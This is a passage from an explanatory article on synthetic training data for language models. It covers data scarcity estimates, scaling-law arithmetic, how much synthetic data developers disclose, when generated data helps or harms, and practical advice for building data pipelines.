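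*Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025) also measured the readability and naturalness of the generated text. In eight of ten languages, sentences from at least one model averaged above 5 out of 7. Sentences in Kanuri and Kinande, the languages with the least data, averaged below 4.

Studies that trained a model on generated text had more encouraging results, at least for languages the generator can write. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 languages on three tasks. The best methods, which combined examples in the target language with revision by a model, came within 5% of the results from human data in some settings. *BhashaKritika* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model trained on synthetic text for Indian languages closely matched one trained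 on real text.

In *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024), models trained only on machine-translated text did slightly worse overall than models trained on clean human text. In English, the gap was larger for judging whether a sentence is grammatical than for other tasks. This may be because translated text can convey a topic or an opinion well enough while using a narrower range of sentence structures.

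In creative writing, researchers have measured a loss of variety in generated stories and, to some extent, in the stories of models trained on generated text. The Olmo 3 Think model's stories became less varied after it trained on other models' answers, but the experiment had no matching model trained on human answers, so the loss may have come from fine-tuning in general rather than from generated text. This loss may not matter to someone who wants one good story, but a magazine editor who needs a hundred would soon notice the repetition.

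### Knowing what is missing

Generated text can fill a gap only if someone knows what is missing and the generator can produce it. The grammar experiment met both conditions, because BLiMP identified the weak constructions and a large model could write examples from a template. For Hitu, the gap was obvious, but the models needed a dictionary and a native speaker's sentences to fill it.

A model's ratings may also fail to show whether it has filled the gap. Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the Hitu texts on the five-point scale. Its scores averaged 1.2 points higher than native speakers' scores, and its ranking of the texts had a correlation of only 0.15 with theirs.

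With the Reddit post, the difficulty is knowing which replies to ask for. A model could probably write a mocking reply, or argue that ignoring politics is a privilege, if a developer requested it. Wu and Khatua suggest guiding generation with a small set of real replies, which would reveal some of the missing types. To reproduce them in the right proportions, the developer would also need to know how many people respond in each way, which requires collecting replies from the people the simulator is supposed to replace.

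## How far can a training pipeline rely on generated data?

Collecting human text is slow, while the computing power for training grows quickly. Figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, reported in Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), amount to a fivefold annual increase in the compute used to train notable models and a 2.8-fold annual increase in the size of language-model datasets. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the industry's total additions of new computing capacity double more slowly, every nine months.

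Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the effective stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough to train on and accounts for training on the same text several times. In 2022, the same researchers expected high-quality text to run short by 2026. They later postponed that date, and PBS reported that developers had meanwhile found ways to get more from the data they had.

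A worked example shows how quickly compute could use up this stock. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters and D training tokens needs about C = 6ND calculations. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, which gives

C = 0.3 × D², or D = √(C/0.3)

A hundred times more compute therefore calls for ten times more data and a model ten times larger. In *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, Parekh (2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The table starts from that figure. Its last column is for a developer who trains a smaller model for longer, on 200 tokens per parameter.

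| Calculations | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 200 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10^28 | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |
| 10^29 | 577 trillion | 1,826 trillion |

The first row is not an estimate of OpenAI's dataset, because some of the compute may have gone into reinforcement learning. But if compute doubles every five months, it will grow a hundredfold in less than three years, which would push the need for data past Epoch AI's central estimate in both columns. Villalobos (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, notes that the date when data runs out depends partly on how far developers exceed the usual number of tokens per parameter. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, think leading models exceed it by up to 100 times.

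The shortage is worse in most other languages than in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If its share of Epoch AI's estimated stock of text is the same, developers have only about 4 trillion tokens of Chinese to train on.

Rewriting can extend the supply of human text, but only by a fixed factor. SynPro got 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens from a small corpus as repetition did. If that held for all public text, 300 trillion tokens would be equivalent to between 1,000 and 1,560 trillion. Because compute grows with the square of the data, this would support 12 to 27 times as much compute, or 18 to 24 months of growth at the AI Index's rate. The assumption is generous, since SynPro's main runs used at most 4 billion tokens of human text.

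Past progress in pretraining has depended heavily on better data. Patel and Han combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years and trained small models on the combinations. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Most of the data gains came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, but they warn that this kind of progress will stall if generated text cannot extend a corpus, because filtering can only improve a fixed collection so much. They also suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

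### What developers disclose

The amount of synthetic text in the largest open training sets grew about ten-thousandfold in three years. The first Phi model used about 1 billion synthetic tokens in 2023. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* reports that the corpus for Arcee's Trinity models has more than 10 trillion synthetic tokens and 10 trillion web tokens, though Arcee's technical report on Trinity Large gives a lower figure of over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Niklaus and colleagues report that NVIDIA researchers rephrased 2 trillion tokens for the Nemotron-CC dataset, and that Phi-4 and Qwen 3 are among the models pretrained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

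| Model or dataset | Synthetic tokens | Share of corpus | Main kind | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 1 billion | 14% | Textbooks and exercises | Mostly pretraining |
| SYNTH | Almost 80 billion | 100% | Questions and reasoning based on Wikipedia | Pretraining |
| FinePhrase | 486 billion | – | Tables, tutorials, FAQs and word problems | Pretraining |
| Nemotron-CC | 2 trillion | – | Rephrased web pages | Pretraining |
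| Trinity | 8 to over 10 trillion | 40–50% | Rewritten web pages | Pretraining |

FinePhrase and Nemotron-CC are datasets for other developers to use, so their share of a corpus depends on the mix each developer chooses. The share for Trinity assumes a total of 20 trillion tokens.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have the strongest models, generally do not publish the size of their pretraining corpora or the share that is synthetic. DatologyAI says that developers "from open weights to frontier labs" use rephrased data, and Patel and Han say that the labs obviously use synthetic data widely, but neither source gives a figure for any closed model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether generated text makes up 5% or 80% of such a model's pretraining data.

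The published figures show that a large model can train on a corpus that is about half synthetic, but not that it could train without the other half. Most of Trinity's synthetic tokens restate human web pages, so people supplied much of the content in both halves.

### How long do gains from synthetic mathematics last?

*Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (Qin, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studies how performance changes as a developer adds synthetic data. Its system, SynthLLM, selects good web pages on a subject, has open models write questions based on them, and generates the answers. One of its methods extracts concepts from many pages and links them in a graph, so a question can combine ideas that no single page discusses together. A thousand concepts form almost 500,000 pairs. Many will make poor questions, but the method still gets more out of a limited set of sources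 than rewriting one page at a time.

According to Microsoft Research's *SynthLLM*, models fine-tuned on this data followed a *rectified scaling law*. The usual form of that law is

L(D) = E + B / (D₀ + D^β)

D is the amount of fine-tuning data, and D₀ represents what the model learned about the task in pretraining. Without D₀, the formula would give an infinite error for a model with no fine-tuning, even though such a model can solve some problems.

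In mathematics, the gains began to tail off near 300 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model approached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, and a 3-billion-parameter model did so at 4 trillion. By the 6ND estimate of training compute, the larger model needs a third less compute to reach that point. The trillion-token figures probably come from the fitted curve rather than completed runs, because 4 trillion tokens of generated mathematics would be enormous for a fine-tuning study.

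The gap between human and generated text may not explain the levelling-off. Any scaling law with a constant E levels off eventually, including one for human text. To attribute the levelling-off to generated data, researchers would need a matching curve for human-written problems, and few collections of those are large enough. In *A Tale of Tails*, a learner with enough memory plateaus once it has learned everything the generator covers. But the SynthLLM plateau moved with the size of the learner, which suggests that the learner's capacity matters too.

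### Should human text come last?

The order of training data may matter as much as the mix of human and generated examples. In Li and Zou's linear model, training on all the generated examples first removes the error floor, because they then affect only the starting point for training on human data. The errors they introduce fade as the model trains on more human examples.

This gives an exact condition for when generated data helps. In the simplest case, the learner has a single weight, which starts at w₀ and should end at θ. The generator's weight is off by δ, and its answers contain noise of variance σ². Training first on M generated examples lowers the final error only if

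δ² + σ²/M < (w₀ − θ)²

The left side is the expected squared error after the generated examples, and the right side is the squared error of the untrained learner. Suppose the true weight is 2, the learner starts at 0 and σ² is 30. If the generator's weight is 3, more than ten examples help. If its weight is 3.9, the developer needs at least 77. If its weight is 4.5, the generated examples do harm however many there are, because 4.5 is farther from the true weight than 0 is. Each later human example shrinks both the benefit and the harm, so the choice of generator matters most when human data is scarce.

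If a developer mixes the two sources throughout, a larger model loses more to the generator's errors. With plenty of data and constants left out, Li and Zou's formula for the error of a model with *m* adjustable weights is

m^(1−a) + s² × (1 − m^(1−b))

Here *s* is the generated share. The exponent *a* describes how quickly the patterns in the data become less important, and *b* does the same for the generator's errors. The first term comes from patterns that the model is too small to represent, and it shrinks as the model grows. The second term grows towards s², because a larger model can copy the generator's errors in more detail.

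Suppose half the data is generated and both exponents are 1.5. Going from 100 weights to 10,000 raises the second term from 0.225 to 0.248 but lowers the first from 0.1 to 0.01. The generated data adds more error to the larger model, but the total error still falls from 0.325 to 0.258. The total can eventually rise with model size if *b* is smaller than *a*, meaning that the generator's errors are spread across many minor patterns rather than a few major ones.

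Li and Zou saw the same effects in an image classifier and in language models trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. WikiText-103 contains about 100 million tokens, enough for a model of only 5 million parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The Trinity corpus is about 200,000 times larger, so the support for putting human text last in a large training run is mainly theoretical.

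DatologyAI describes rephrasing legal documents for Thomson Reuters and using them in *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The model gained 5 percentage points on legal benchmarks, for less than 1% of the original pretraining budget. The method also repeated the original documents, which may account for some of the gain. The result is compatible with Li and Zou because their learner has to match human data, which is a different target from being a good legal assistant. Rewritten legal documents may be closer to that second target than ordinary web text is.

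### Does OpenAI's progress rule out a data wall?

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), shows that the pretraining loss of the company's models has kept falling. It should be levelling off if developers had hit a data shortage they could not overcome. According to the overfeed.news summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-3.5 was therefore as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model among 2.1.

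Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed pretraining loss figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, which evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, each further reduction takes more data than the last. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the data to confirm that pretraining has not stalled. Kaplan (2026) has since published a curve for Anthropic's models, whose loss is also falling, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

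These results are strong evidence that the leading companies have not yet hit a general data wall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. An observer in late 2025 could easily have mistaken this plateau for a limit.

However, OpenAI measured the loss on code from its own codebase. Programmers can check code by running it, so generated training data should work especially well for code. Better prediction of code is weak evidence of how well a model handles obscure poets or small languages. If models wrote some of the test code, that code would also be easier for other models to predict than human code. Mowshowitz adds that the test set is small and that a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may have affected the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord has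 suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

The figures also do not measure what synthetic data contributed. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, suggests that progress accelerated because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem and applied two years of research at once, with far more compute available. That research may or may not have included better synthetic data. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of larger compute budgets from that of better methods. To isolate the effect of synthetic data, OpenAI would have to compare models trained with and without it.

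Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effect of some of the most important uses of generated data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which happens after developers measure pretraining loss and in effect trains a model on its own answers, using a verifier to check them.

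The recent drop in loss has not produced an equally sharp change in general capability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices stayed on their earlier trends. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

### Practical consequences

Developers should keep their human text, because in theoretical work on repeated training, keeping it stops errors from growing without limit. They should also record when they collected it, since newer web pages contain more generated text and a page's age is hard to recover later. The Pew Research Center found that only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl sample had a publication date in their code. A copy crawled before 30 November 2022 is good evidence that a person wrote the page, but only if the developer recorded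 the crawl date.

Generated text should be based on a source document when facts matter and checked by a verifier when its answers can be checked, though neither guarantees good data. DatologyAI claims that with rephrasing, the drift that causes collapse "never gets started". That is too strong, because rewrites can still lose facts or all follow the same template. A developer can catch such problems by comparing a sample of rewrites with their sources before generating trillions of tokens.

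Varying the prompts usually helps more than using a larger generator. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, the generator's size mattered much less than the choice of prompt above about 1 billion parameters. It also helps to test each format separately, because an average can hide a bad one. A public NVIDIA dataset that combines five formats scored 13.54, close to the best web corpus, but when Niklaus and colleagues tested the five prompts individually, the scores ranged from 11.81 to 14.58.

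Small generators also save compute. Reading or writing a token takes about two calculations per parameter, so a generator with 1 billion parameters that reads 10 trillion tokens and writes another 10 trillion needs about 4 × 10^22 calculations. Training a 100-billion-parameter learner on the output takes 150 times as many. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, the rewriting would take almost half as many calculations as the training. Generation takes more chip time than these counts suggest, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

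Benchmarks alone are not enough to judge generated data, because generated questions often resemble test questions. A test on held-out human text can reveal losses that benchmarks miss, particularly if the text predates ChatGPT and the developer reports results separately by subject and by how rare the facts are. A single average could hide a loss of rare facts like the one in *ContinuousBench*. Private text, such as a company's own code or documents, is also useful because it is unlikely to be in a web crawl.

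Developers can't safely copy the share of generated text from a published study, because the best share differed widely between studies and, in Yang's experiments, rose with model size. Li and Zou's theory suggests that the best share instead falls with model size when the generator makes systematic errors. A developer can try several shares at two or three model sizes, check whether the best share differs between sizes, and repeat the test whenever the generator or the prompts change. A run that only repeats the human text is a useful comparison, because up to about four repetitions do little harm and need no generator.
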